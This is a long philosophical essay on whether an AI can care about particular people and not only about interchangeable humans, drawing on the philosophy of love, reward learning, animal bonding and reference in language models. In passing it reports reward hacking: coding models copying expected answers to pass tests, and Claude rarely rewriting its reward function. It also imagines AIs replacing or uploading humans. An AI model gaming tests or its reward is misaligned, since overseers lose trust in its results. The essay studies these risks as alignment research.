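Nebel's version of the bias, on which we preserve something for its own good, suits people better than bridges, because people can clearly be better or worse off. An AI could apply it to billions of strangers, including babies, knowing only that they exist and that death would harm them. But if the AI gave a fixed weight to this reason for preserving people, substitutes who were happy enough or needed few enough resources could still outweigh it.

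### Trading up

Someone who loves his wife can usually give reasons, perhaps that she is funny, brave and patient with his mother. If he loves her for these qualities, he seems to have even more reason to love a woman who is funnier, braver and more patient. Philosophers of love call this the trading-up problem. It also arises for an AI that values humans because they think, feel and love, since it might be able to make beings who do all three better.

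Robert Nozick noticed that love can begin with someone's characteristics and still not transfer to another person who "scores" higher on them. Christopher Grau (2010), in *Love and History*, explains this with Kraut's comparison of love to a proper name. A name can refer to someone even when the speaker is wrong about him. Someone whose only belief about Chubby Checker is the false one that he wrote "The Twist" can still refer to him by name. If parental love instead went to whoever best fitted a description, a father who knew his son poorly might find that another boy fitted his beliefs about his son better, and would have to conclude that he had been worrying about the wrong child.

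Kraut's comparison helps separate the ground of love, which gives rise to it, from its focus, the person loved. People may have first called a substance "water" because it was clear and drinkable, but the word refers to the substance itself, H₂O. Similarly, a woman's humour may be the ground of her husband's love without being what he loves. This answers Ingmar Persson, who argued that if someone's features cause us to love her, those features must be what we love.

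The comparison describes an attachment to one person but does not show that anyone ought to have it. For an AI to have such an attachment to billions of strangers, it would need some link to each of them, like the link between a name and the person it refers to. Official records might supply many of these links, but they are not enough for attachment, since a tax office can have records of millions of people without being attached to any of them.

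Grau also thinks that someone who loves another person only as a collection of characteristics has a reason to want her never to change. An AI that valued people only for their present qualities might similarly prefer to keep them as they are. If it cared about the individuals, it could let them grow up, change their minds and lose qualities it had valued.

### Reasons to keep this person

Harry Frankfurt thought that a lover cares about someone in their "sheer particularity", not as an example of a type. He held that love gives the loved one value for the lover, instead of responding to value that was already there. Parents, for example, do not examine a newborn and conclude that it deserves their love. On this view, a lover is never tempted to replace the loved one with someone better, because the love was not based on qualities that someone else might have more of.

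An AI could in principle love billions of strangers in this way, since the love would not depend on their merits or on having met them. But if love is what gives its object this value, an AI that instead loved a particular heap of paperclips would not be mistaken. Frankfurt's view describes what developers would have to produce, but it gives an AI that lacked such love no reason to acquire it.

Niko Kolodny, in contrast, understands love as valuing a relationship. A charming stranger has not been your friend for twenty years, so she cannot offer what you value in your friend. Wong's *A Temporal Relationship Theory for the Justification of Love* builds on this idea to explain why people fall in love for particular reasons but can go on loving when those reasons are gone. Wong argues that neither the loved person's qualities nor the mere fact that they are that person can explain both.

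Relationships would give an AI reason to care about the people it knew. It might have long histories with its regular users, but it would have none with a baby, a prisoner without a computer or a herder who has never been online. Weaker relationships could also count, such as belonging to the species that built the AI. But an engineered human might belong to that species too, and then the relationship would give the AI no reason to prefer existing people over engineered replacements.

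Grau emphasizes history and tests the idea with duplicates. Hugh LaFollette imagined a woman, Jane, who would not drop her friend Sarah for a similar woman, because Jane and Sarah share a store of experiences. Grau points out that this reason fails if the newcomer is an exact copy with all of Sarah's apparent memories, since the copy could reminisce with Jane just as well. Parfit accepted this consequence, claiming that if he loved a woman named Mary Smith and she used a machine that made a replica of her, he ought to love the replica too. Grau thinks that such a copy has only a simulated history, and that Jane would have lost Sarah even if Jane never noticed any difference.

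Grau does not try to justify our attachment to particular people by appeal to something deeper. He compares it to concern for oneself. Most people care that they themselves go on living, not just that someone like them does, but they would struggle to say why. Mark Johnston made the related point that nothing further justifies the wish for the world to go better. Grau concludes that our attachment to particular people is a source of reasons and does not itself need a reason.

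This is a good reply to a utilitarian who calls the attachment irrational, since the utilitarian also starts from a concern that has no deeper justification. It is less useful for an AI, because Johnston defends people's concern for themselves and those close to them partly on the grounds that they find it utterly natural, and an AI might not. Grau's argument would not show that an AI without the attachment was making a mistake.

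An AI could still take a stranger's history into account, since everyone has a particular origin and past, whether or not the AI played any part in it. But people usually become irreplaceable to their friends through a shared history, and no AI has one with all eight billion people.

### Equal worth without exchange

David Velleman (1999), in *Love as a Moral Emotion*, offers an answer that could apply to everyone. He begins with a puzzle from childhood. Adults tell a child that she is special and irreplaceable, and then tell her that everyone is. They may explain that nobody else is quite like her, but the same is true of every other person and every snowflake.

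Velleman thinks this explanation rests on the wrong idea of value. If a child were irreplaceable only because nobody else had her qualities, she would be like the one applicant who fits an extremely detailed job description. A replacement would be hard to find but still possible. He relies instead on Kant's distinction between price and dignity. Something has a price if an equivalent can take its place, and a dignity if it has no equivalent. Each person has a dignity because of what Kant called rational nature, which Velleman understands as the capacity to care about things reflectively, not as intelligence.

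Everyone with this capacity has the same dignity, but Velleman argues that this doesn't make people interchangeable. He distinguishes judging how valuable something is from responding to its value. Two banknotes of equal value are a fair exchange. Two children also have equal value, but the right response to a child's value is to appreciate that child and refuse to compare her with potential replacements. A reason that applies to everyone can therefore support care for each person as an individual.

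A utilitarian might ask why we should give dignity this response rather than create more people who have it. Velleman answers that comparison is appropriate when we choose among results we could bring about, whereas a person already exists and calls for a response as she is. An AI that could manufacture people would complicate this answer, because it would have to choose which people to create. But until it created them, they would not exist to be responded to, and people already alive still could not be exchanged, because of their dignity.

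This answer is the most promising for an AI dealing with strangers, because it requires neither a relationship nor a common past. But by itself it does not amount to much care. Velleman denies that love involves a standing desire to benefit someone, and Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, observe that he models love on respect rather than on seeking another's good. He thinks respect mainly stops us from acting against people and does not require us to preserve or promote rational nature. An AI with only this attitude might never exchange one person for another, yet still let everyone starve.

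An AI that refused to compare people would also have no guidance when it had one dose of medicine and two patients. It could draw lots, or compare what the medicine would do for each patient, without treating the survivor as compensation for the one who died. It would also need another reason to protect newborns, who cannot yet care about anything reflectively.

### Staying with the same person

Care for particular people also has limits. If a system cared only about the people alive on its first day and formed no new attachments, it would probably have nobody left to care about after 125 years.

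An AI that cared about particular people would also need a way to tell when someone was still the same person. Suppose it scanned everyone's brain, destroyed the originals and ran exact copies in software. Parfit thought that what matters is psychological continuity, whatever causes it, so if the copies really had our mental lives, they would preserve what mattered. Grau thinks his own view of love fits best with theories on which a person survives only if a functioning brain does. On those theories, the AI would have killed everyone and replaced them with copies.

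The AI could pass the substitution test in either case. It might sincerely regard every person as irreplaceable and still destroy every brain, because it believed that nobody would be lost. Loving people more would not correct this mistake, since the AI would be wrong about who they were.

A person's history does not always identify a single individual to care about either. If an AI divided someone into two people, each with half of the original brain and all of the original memories, both would have the same past and origin. If the AI's attachment was based on that past, it would have no reason to favor one over the other. It would have to care about both, or accept that its attachment no longer had a single object.

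An AI does not need to solve these problems to be safer than one that ignores them. It could treat any change that might end a person's existence as a possible death, and refuse to make it without that person's informed consent. This would protect someone who thinks a copy would not be her, while letting someone who agrees with Parfit choose to be copied. Young children could not give informed consent, so the AI should be especially cautious with them.

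### A mixed form of care

The arrangement suggested by Dreier's second-order desire combines both kinds of care. In the notation used earlier, it consists of a general desire and many particular ones:

- Forming attachments: The system wants that ∀x (x is human → it comes to care about x)
- Keeping them: ∀x (the system has come to care about x → it wants x to fare well)

The general desire gives the system no reason to make more humans, since the system can fulfil it by caring about those who exist. Velleman's account helps justify the particular desires, because a feature everyone has can be the reason for an attachment to each person. But the system must also want people to do well, and the kind of respect Velleman describes does not guarantee that.

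For people not yet conceived, the system would need Hare's de dicto sense of "better". If a woman asked whether to wait three months before conceiving, it could advise her to wait because her child, whoever that turned out to be, would be healthier. If she had not waited and now had a six-year-old with a health defect, the system's attachment to that child would rule out replacing the child with a healthier one. Its view of health would be the same in both cases, but it would reason differently because a particular child now existed.

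The hardest question is how the system should value people it could create. If it did not value new lives at all, it might be indifferent to humanity coming to an end. If it valued them enough to offset the loss of existing people, it would again have a reason to replace those people. A mixed form of care could let the system value good new lives but forbid it to count them as compensation for taking away someone's life or support.

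That rule would have to apply before anyone was created as well as afterwards, because the system would become attached to the newcomers too. In the earlier example, an AI with 1,000 units could support the three living people and at most seventy engineered humans. If it made a hundred, it would care about 103 people and be unable to support them all. Refusing to replace anyone would then not keep everyone alive, so the system would also have to limit how many people it made.

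## Whether training by reward can tie care to particular people

A developer who wanted this mixed form of care would have to train it into a system, mainly through reward. Reward can favour attachment to particular people only if the score sometimes depends on who they are, and in ordinary training it rarely does.

### What a rating records

Developers often obtain rewards by asking people to compare a model's outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the original experiment, which *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* describes, people rated which of two videos of a simulation was better. With a language model, they compare two answers to the same message. Nobody can rate every answer, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer y to a message x a score r(x, y), and a standard formula turns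 the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(raters prefer answer A to answer B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

If A scores 2 points more than B, the formula predicts that raters will prefer A about 88 per cent of the time. Training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers.

The reward r(x, y) depends on who sent the message only through what the message says. If Anna and Ben send the same words, the same answer gets the same score. If Anna mentions that she has asthma and misses her brother, a good answer will take this into account, but it would score just as well if a stranger had typed her message. A label in the text marks her messages as coming from "the user", a role anyone can occupy. The rater is often not Anna but someone the developer pays to judge what a user would want.

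The people who fill a role can also change. If inspectors judge a school by its average exam mark, the school can improve its score by teaching its pupils better, or by getting rid of weak pupils and admitting strong ones. Suppose an AI system's reward were the average satisfaction of its three users, who rate it 4, 8 and 9, for an average of 7. If the system annoyed the first user until he left, and a newcomer who rated it 9 took his place, the average would rise to about 8.7. The system would have increased its reward by replacing a user, even if it had no power to create people. Ratings of single answers don't create this incentive, but they don't give the system any reason to care who its users are either.

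### Cares that earn the same reward

Three systems could be equally helpful to the people they know even if one cares only about a fixed list of individuals, another cares about whoever is human, and a third becomes attached to each human it deals with.

| Episode | Cares about a fixed list | Cares about whoever is human | Forms attachments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone on the list asks for help | Helps and earns the reward | Helps and earns the reward | Helps and earns the reward |
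| A stranger asks for help | Has no reason of its own to help, so earns less | Helps and earns the reward | Helps and earns the reward |
| An equally good substitute could take someone's place | Counts a loss | Counts no loss | Counts a loss |

Training involves many strangers, so reward works against caring only about a fixed list of people, unless the people on the list want strangers helped too. But reward can't separate care for whoever is human from a tendency to form attachments, because training includes no episodes like the one in the table's last row.

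More training of the same kind would not help. Suppose that before training, a learner is nine times as likely to end up caring about whoever is human as to form attachments to particular people. Evidence changes these odds only if it fits one outcome better than the other. Every episode fits both equally well, so the odds are still nine to one after a million episodes. Training a neural network isn't exactly weighing evidence, but the result is similar. Which kind of care the network learns depends on its biases, such as which concepts it already has and which solutions it finds first.

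Alex Turner, an AI researcher, has made the same point about agents that learn to reach a goal. If the goal is the only red object, selecting agents for reward selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for reaching the goal.

The biases probably favour care for whoever is human. That requires only the concept of a human, whereas staying attached to a particular person also requires recognizing them when they return, and a language model keeps no record of earlier conversations unless developers provide one. Simplicity doesn't settle the matter, though, because kindness in Christiano's sense is also a simple rule, and it would count replacing anyone who wanted to stay as a loss.

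Some goals other than kindness would also make a weak AI system behave well. In an online discussion of whether AIs would be nice by default, one participant described two such goals. A system might try to satisfy whatever preferences people have at each moment, in which case a powerful version could make people easier to please. Or it might try to satisfy people's present preferences forever, in which case a powerful version would prevent them from changing their minds. A weak system could do neither, so it would seem nice. Another participant replied that real niceness includes respecting people's wish for their preferences to keep developing, and that the kindest person you know might well stay kind after becoming the most powerful being in the world. That is plausible, but a developer who has only seen a system while it was weak can't tell whether it resembles that person.

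### What people's choices leave out

Human choices also don't show whether someone cares about particular people or about whoever counts as human. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures of possible worlds and asks him to rank them. In some of these worlds, a genocide is under way in a distant country, but he notices only if the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that he prefers an unreported genocide to a reported one. He would find it even harder to notice that people had been replaced, since good substitutes would look just as happy in the pictures.

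Wentworth argues that people value things they infer and may never observe. He might want someone who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, and never find out whether they are. He calls such things latent variables in a person's model of the world. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, if any, correspond to these variables, so that an AI can care about those things rather than people's impressions of them.

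A short calculation shows why human choices would reveal so little about replacement. Let w be the welfare in an outcome, and let c be how much worse someone thinks the outcome is if a substitute has taken a person's place:

- Care for the individual: the outcome is worth w − c with a replacement, and w without one
- Care for whoever fits: the outcome is worth w either way

People have to choose based on what they expect to happen, so the two valuations of an action differ by c multiplied by the probability that the action leads to a replacement. At present that probability is practically zero for anything people do. Someone whose c is huge would therefore make the same choices as someone whose c is zero, and an AI that studied those choices could not work out c. Wentworth makes a similar point about people he will never meet. He values their happiness, but his choices don't affect it, so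 they don't show that he values it.

The AI could instead describe its possible actions and ask people to rank them. Wentworth thinks this would fail too, because people can't predict all the effects of an action. They may also lack the concepts to understand it, as premodern people lacked the idea of genetic engineering. A rater might approve a plan for "renewing the population" without realizing what it involved.

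Some latent variables may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. "The same person" is more likely to correspond to something, because human bodies and memories are real patterns that a very different mind could also recognize. But if someone copied or divided a person, those patterns would no longer together identify one person, and an AI might find nothing else in the world that settled which result was the original.

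A commenter objected that an advanced AI would understand what people meant. Wentworth answered that understanding isn't enough. An AI trained to make him press a button might know exactly what he wanted from a fusion generator and still design one with side effects he wouldn't notice until after he had pressed the button. Likewise, an AI could know that people want to be kept and not replaced, but its training would still have to make it care about that.

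### A learner that favours its own kind

Phil Goetz, who has written about these questions on AI forums, fears that an AI might learn from human behaviour to care about AIs. He considers inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people value from what they do. Such a system would soon see that humans care about humans, but it could read this value in three ways:

- De re: I care about humans.
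- De dicto: ∀x (x has feature F → I care about x).
- De se: I care about my own kind.

These values would lead to much the same behaviour in a human, but not in an AI that adopted them. An AI with the de re value would still care about humans. One with the de dicto value would care about anything that had the feature F, whatever F turned out to be. One with the de se value would care about AIs, because they are its own kind.

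Goetz thinks a learner would find the de re reading implausible, because it would be an extraordinary coincidence if people had picked one species to care about and it happened to be their own. He thinks the de dicto reading is somewhat more likely, since a few related features might explain many human concerns, but unstable, because AIs might have more of those features than humans do. In a story he wrote, an AI believes people's claim that general principles justify their values, finds that AIs meet those principles better than humans do, and decides that AIs should become the custodians of life on Earth. Goetz considers the de se reading the most likely because it involves no coincidence and, he thinks, evolutionary theory requires it.

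In Goetz's de re reading, the object of care is the human species, not any particular human. So even this reading, which he considers safe for humans, would not protect the people now alive from being replaced by new members of the species.

One commenter replied that inverse reinforcement learning doesn't work like this. A system that watches a man trying to get a cookie learns that he wants a cookie, and doesn't start wanting cookies for itself. By the same reasoning, a system that watches a woman protect her son would learn that she wants that boy to be safe. If its job were to help her, it would protect him, not a robot it regarded as its own child. The commenter accepted that Goetz's worry might apply to vaguer plans in which an AI learns human values and then adopts them.

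Goetz answered that knowing the man wants a cookie isn't enough to help him. The system would also need to know why he wants it and how hungry he is, or it would pursue cookies the way the AI in a well-known thought experiment pursues paperclips. He doubted that an AI could understand human values well enough to act on them while keeping them separate from its own. He said that an AI that acquired human values as its own would treat humans the way humans treat cattle.

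The commenter's argument is more convincing than Goetz's when a system is learning to help particular people, because understanding why someone wants something doesn't require wanting it too. A good doctor can understand why a patient wants to smoke without wanting to smoke. Goetz's argument is stronger against a developer who hopes that an AI will absorb human morality as a whole, because much of that morality is expressed in words like "our" and "us".

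Another critic asked why an AI couldn't value humans as people value their children, sometimes above themselves. Parental love is partly de se. A father cares about *his* child, and that relation directs his care to one particular child rather than to fathers in general. An AI's de se care could similarly be for "the people who made me" or "the people I have helped" rather than for other AIs, and it could stay with those people as individuals.

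Reward can also discourage favouritism towards AIs more easily than it can discourage replacement. In ordinary training, a user might ask a system to shut down another AI program that is wasting her money. A system that favours AIs has a reason to refuse, and it will receive less reward if it does. A capable system might still hide its preference, but its reward would at least depend on whether it complied.

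### General rewards and individual bonds

A learned value need not resemble the reward that produced it. Turner and Quintin Pope have argued that human values consist of many "shards", separate influences on decisions that reward builds up over time. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, gives the example of a friend's smile. The smile triggers a reward in the brain, and credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke.

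According to Turner, reward strengthens whatever thinking was going on when it arrived. If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it was probably attending to the rubbish, so it learns to care about the rubbish and not about the reward. A person can learn to care about a friend in the same way. Many people's smiles could trigger the reward he gets from his friend's smile, but the thoughts it strengthens are about that friend. If he had instead learned to value smiles in general, he would be happy to swap his friend for a more cheerful stranger.

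However, the mechanism doesn't always produce attachment to an individual. *Shard Theory*, a later post that asks whether the theory is true of humans, recounts Turner and Pope's example of a baby who likes juice and learns to reach for the pouch. Any pouch of juice would satisfy the baby. Friends may be different because jokes and plans that work with one may fail with another, while the baby gains nothing by telling pouches apart.

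A language model in ordinary training is more like the baby. It deals with huge numbers of users, most of them briefly, and all these conversations adjust the same network. The role of user comes up again and again. If Turner and Pope are right, such training is therefore most likely to produce concern for users in general. A system that dealt with the same people for years, and kept learning from each of them, would be more likely to form individual bonds.

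Others doubt that systems will learn to value anything except reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from gwern, a pseudonymous writer, that a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that pursue reward. Turner's argument was about algorithms that adjust behaviour directly, without using a model of the world to plan ahead. In 2025, he also conceded that he had overlooked the fact that language models already have the concept of reward when reward training begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward itself. He now considers this more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that mainly seeks reward. Such a system would have no attachment to its users, since anyone who could give it a high score would serve equally well.

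### Ewes and rats

Mammals differ in whether a mother cares for her own young or for any young. *Conserved and differing functions of the endocrine system across different social systems* describes rat mothers as having no specific preference for their own offspring. Virgin female rats usually avoid pups, but when researchers injected the hormone oxytocin into their brains, they began caring for pups within hours, although other strains have not always responded this way. Rats' care is close to the de dicto kind because it extends to any pup.

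Ewes start with a general response too. The fluid that covers a newborn lamb repels a ewe throughout pregnancy, but around the time of birth it strongly attracts her. *The main but not the accessory olfactory system* reports that it attracts her even to a model lamb. Over the next two to four hours, according to *Neurophysiological Mechanisms of Cow–Calf Bonding in Buffalo and Other Farm Animals*, she learns the smell of her own lamb, and from then on she rejects all others. *The Effect of Environment and Husbandry Practices on Sheep Welfare* reports that by about twelve hours after birth, she can identify her lamb from a distance by sight and sound.

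*Dairy Buffalo Behavior* reports that ewes without a sense of smell could not recognize their own lambs and let other lambs suckle. An animal can therefore be willing to care without being able to single out an individual.

*Neonatal Suckling, Oxytocin, and Early Infant Attachment to the Mother* proposes that selective bonds are more likely in species where mothers raise only one or two young, the young move around a great deal, and the risk of caring for the wrong one is high. A lamb can stand soon after birth and wander up to any ewe in the flock, so a ewe that fed every lamb would waste milk on other ewes' offspring. Newborn rats stay in the nest, so a mother that feeds any pup she finds there will usually be feeding her own.

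As sheep evolved, they repeatedly faced the case in the last row of the table, and those that accepted a substitute were at a disadvantage. Rats faced that case much less often. This fits the underdetermination argument well and suggests that training on such cases could make a difference. But ewes also evolved a brain that is ready to learn one smell during a few particular hours, and an AI may have nothing similar. A critic of shard theory similarly argued that people can rely on a dog's affection only because the dog's reward system already has something like compassion in it.

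The ewe's bond isn't an ideal model either. Shepherds can sometimes get a ewe to adopt an orphan by dressing it in the skin of her dead lamb. Perhaps she cares about her own lamb and has mistaken the orphan for it, or perhaps she only ever cared about whichever lamb had that smell. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. She will also drive away a hungry orphan if nobody has disguised it. A developer would want a system that cares for newcomers as readily as a rat does and stays as loyal as a ewe to those it already cares for.

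### AI mothers

Some people hope to base an AI's care for humans on motherhood. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reported in August 2025 that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, wanted developers to give AI "maternal instincts". "They will be the mothers, and we will be the babies," Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying. Hinton expects superintelligent AI to want to survive and gain control, and the only example he could give of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one was a mother and her baby.

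Hinton saw giving AI maternal instincts as the only way for things to end well. According to ABC 17 News, he warned that an AI that would not parent him would replace him. He thought most AI mothers would not want to remove their maternal instinct, because they would not want people to die. He also said it wasn't clear to him how to build one. He repeated the proposal in Zhao's (2025) interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*.

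Whether maternal instincts would prevent replacement depends on which kind of mother the AI resembled. A human mother wants her own baby, but an AI that resembled a rat mother might care for whichever humans it had and not mind if they were replaced by others the next day. Hinton's comparison depends on a bond with a particular baby, which ordinary reward doesn't select for.

TechCentral.ie cites the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that human maternal instincts depend on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers don't have. The article adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it behaved when its incentives changed. The biology matters less if care depends on a system's choices and not its feelings. A program could learn to recognize and protect an individual without hormones. But the worry about changed incentives remains, because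 a system that only imitated a mother during training might stop once the imitation was no longer rewarded.

Fei-Fei Li, another prominent AI researcher, also disagreed with Hinton. The psychologist Alison Gopnik's *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas* complicates his proposal too, though she was writing about how humans might raise AIs. She observes that many kinds of care are rooted in "very specific and particular relationships". An AI mother to all of humanity would have eight billion children, including many it had never met. Gopnik also observes that being a parent means turning a creature that can't make its own decisions into one that can. By that standard, an AI mother that kept humanity in permanent infancy would be a poor parent even if it never replaced anyone.

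### When the coin moves

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed experimentally that an agent can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, a failure called goal misgeneralization. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far end. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the agents often ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skilfully. The reward had always been for collecting the coin, but going to the end had earned the same reward because the coin was there. Moving the coin in even a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

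Those agents were small networks that had never learned from text. More recent evidence comes from language models that write programs. Developers check these programs with automatic tests, and models sometimes pass by copying the expected answers into the program instead of making it work. Turner said in 2025 that leading models did this often. These models passed the tests without doing what developers wanted. This differs from CoinRun because the reward itself favoured the shortcut.

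It also differs from seeking reward for its own sake. Turner cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic gradually encouraged its model Claude to cheat and eventually gave it the chance to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. These results suggest that models readily exploit a badly designed task but rarely interfere with the reward itself.

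A reward can also go wrong because it includes people's beliefs about how to get what they want. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, argue that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their instrumental goals, which they pursue only as means. Someone who cares about Anna may rate answers highly if they leave her calm and satisfied, because that is usually good for her. But a system that treated calm, satisfied users as the goal could achieve it with users other than Anna, or with users it had engineered to be calm.

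### Putting replacements into training

None of these experiments offered an agent a substitute for someone it had been looking after, but developers could do so in a simulation. Suppose a system looks after a village of characters and can sometimes exchange one of them, Mara, for a newcomer who would be equally happy. The software tracks which character is which, so the developers could make the reward fall whenever Mara disappeared, however well the newcomer did.

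The system might learn to care about Mara, or it might learn only to avoid the exchange command or to keep whoever was called Mara. Developers could rule out many of these shortcuts by varying the episodes. In some, Mara would change her name, appearance and temper while remaining the same character. In others, a newcomer would take over her name and manner. A system attached to Mara would still keep her after she changed, and would reject the newcomer. In more extreme cases, such as copying or dividing her, developers would have to decide which character counted as Mara, and so would be teaching the system a disputed theory of personal identity.

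Even then, some alternatives would remain, such as caring about whoever lived in the village on the first day. This would matter little, because caring about people under a description with a fixed date protects the present population about as well as de re care does.

Tests could also measure how strong an attachment was. If the system kept Mara when the newcomer would yield five times as much welfare per unit of resources, but exchanged her when the ratio was twenty, its λ (the extra weight it gave her welfare) would lie between 4 and 19. A system with a firm rule or a reserved budget would keep her at every ratio. To separate attachment from kindness in Christiano's sense, developers could make Mara sincerely indifferent to being exchanged. A kind system would then have no objection on her behalf, but an attached one would still count the exchange as a loss. To check that the system wasn't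 merely reluctant to change things, developers could see whether it would exchange an object, such as a wheelbarrow, for a better one.

Such tests would be better at revealing danger than at establishing safety. A system that readily replaced Mara would have shown that it could care for someone without caring which person it was. A system that kept her might be attached to her, but it might also have recognized the test or treat fictional characters differently from people. Developers can't check by letting it replace real people, so they would still be relying on its behavior in simulations to generalize to real cases.

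Developers can make some rewards depend on real individuals now, though. They could follow the same people over time, instead of averaging the ratings of whoever is using a system, and count anyone it drove away as a failure. In the earlier example, the man who left would count as a zero, so the average for the original three users would fall from 7 to about 5.7, even if the user who replaced him was very pleased. Training would then reward the system for keeping him in particular, but developers would also have to make sure it didn't keep him by making it hard to leave.

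## Whether a system trained on text can have particular people in mind

Rewards that follow particular people over time can cover only the people a system deals with. A language model's training begins with text in which writers name, describe and mourn many other people. To care about one of them de re, the model would need to have that person in mind, and not just whoever fits what the text says, which philosophers call singular reference. Their two main theories of how a name makes singular reference possible have different consequences for a model that has never met anyone.

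### How a name reaches a person

On the older theory, a name refers to whoever fits the description speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke objected that speakers can be wrong about the person they name, as in the Chubby Checker example. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) makes the point with Luke, a logic student who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano. That sentence wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim in a text message, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel.

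Kripke's alternative was a causal chain. People who knew Peano used the name for him, others learned it from them, and eventually it reached Luke. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), by Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, takes this as its background theory and emphasizes that the chain may have begun before the speaker was born. Hilary Putnam added that speakers can rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to beeches when she says "beech", because she uses the word for the same trees that experts do.

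Whom a model cares about can depend on which theory of names is right. Suppose the only thing a model's training text says about Anna is that she rescued a drowning boy, when in fact her neighbour did. If names work by description, any concern the model acquires for "Anna" is care under the description "whoever rescued the boy", and its object is the neighbour. If names work by causal chains, the model's "Anna" could refer to Anna even though what it had learned about her was false.

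### Ants, students and photocopiers

On the causal theory, a language model can use a name to refer to someone only if the model can join the chain. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine ants at a picnic whose trail happens to look like the sentence Luke sent, though the ants have said nothing about Peano. A sceptic might think a language model is like the ants, because it is trained only on strings of symbols and has never seen, touched or tasted anything the words refer to.

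They answer that the string "Peano" appears in the training text because people used it to refer to Peano, just as it appeared in the sentence Luke read. Luke had no other contact with Peano either, so a lack of experience doesn't by itself prevent a model's words from referring. Reference depends on whether the model belongs to a community of speakers whose use of the name goes back to the man.

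They don't claim to have shown that a model's use of a name refers to anyone. One objection is that a speaker must intend to refer to someone. If this means she must intend to refer to whoever fits her beliefs, Luke's case already refutes the requirement. A weaker requirement is that she implicitly intends to use the name as others do. Young children meet this requirement and ants do not, but models are a hard case because intending anything may require consciousness or goals of one's own.

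Mandelkern and Linzen imagine Izzy, who lives from birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that displays text and sends his replies. If Izzy gradually learned to write sensible messages, most people would accept that he could refer to Peano. The example is good evidence that text can be enough for a human being to refer to someone. It is weaker evidence about language models, because readers will assume that Izzy has a mind and wants to be understood.

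Other philosophers reach similar conclusions by different arguments. Mandelkern and Linzen report that Cappelen and Dever think AI outputs can refer, but that the standard causal theories are modelled too closely on human beings to explain how. Patrick Butlin accepts that the words of chatbots refer but denies that those of bare language models do. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald argue that a text can inherit its meaning from an original. A photocopy of a letter about Anna is about Anna, even if no human supervised the copying. The output of a simple program that predicts each word from the previous thousand inherits its meaning in the same way, since the program mostly reproduces passages of its source. A program that draws single words at random also copies meaningful words, but the sentences it happens to form do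 not seem to mean anything.

A photocopier can produce words that refer to Anna without having anyone in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words refer, which they distinguish from whether the model itself refers. De re care depends on the second question. Something inside the system would have to be about Anna and affect its choices, and her name in the output does not establish that.

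Common names make this harder. Thousands of women are called Maria Garcia, and each use of the name in the training text refers to one of them. But training on all those uses adjusts the same network, so when the model produces the name without further context, the name may trace back to many women at once. Specifying in the prompt which Maria Garcia is meant could solve the problem, but it might do so by adding a description.

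### From referring to caring

A system that can refer to someone need not care about her. A debt collector may have a particular man in mind and keep track of him when he moves, without letting the man's wellbeing affect his choices. Such a collector meets two of the requirements for de re care, reference and tracking, but does not care about the man.

People can also care about someone whose name they don't know. A paramedic treating an unconscious stranger can be concerned for that woman in particular, because he can see and touch her. A language model may have a comparable link to the person writing to it. Her messages cause its replies, so it might refer to her as "you" without knowing anything else about her. Although anyone can be the user, and so anyone can be "you", the word refers to one particular person each time it is used.

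This link is probably a better basis for caring about a particular person than a name learned from text, since it connects the system to someone it can help. But it lasts only as long as the conversation unless developers give the system a way to recognize that person later.

### People the text never names

Most living people are probably never named in a model's training text. Many have never written anything online or had anyone write about them, and a baby born after developers collected the text cannot be in it. Even if the text named a billion living people, which seems generous, seven of the world's eight billion would be missing. Some of those named would appear only in a list of race results or a court record. Training text contains far more about Napoleon and Sherlock Holmes than about almost anyone alive.

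A model that learns to care about people from text alone can care about most of them only through a general description, such as "human" or "existing people who want things". If it became attached only to individuals it could name from its training, it would care mostly about celebrities, authors and the dead. It would not care about a herder whom no text mentions, unless someone it did care about wanted him to fare well.

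The model could construct a description that fits only the herder, such as "the oldest man in the village nearest to this mountain". But it could do so without having him in mind, just as a person can talk about "the shortest spy" without having anyone in mind. To become attached to him, the model would need some further link, perhaps through a conversation, a camera or a neighbour who told it about him.

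Because its training text doesn't cover every living person, a system can't finish training already attached to each of them. It could still have the kindness Christiano describes or a tendency to form attachments, both of which begin with a description without being purely de dicto.

Unlike ordinary reward, text also gives a system practice with cases where one person is substituted for another. In folk tales, fairies steal a baby and leave another in the cradle, and the parents want their own child back. Novelists write about clones and impostors. Bereaved parents write about how little it helped to be told they could have another baby. A model that learned to predict such writing would have to learn that people don't think a replacement makes up for the person they lost.

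But the same text also contains the words of employers who replace workers without regret and utilitarians who defend replaceability, and a model learns to continue those too. Text can teach a model what care for particular people looks like, while later training strongly influences which character the model adopts.

### Whether models distinguish the two readings

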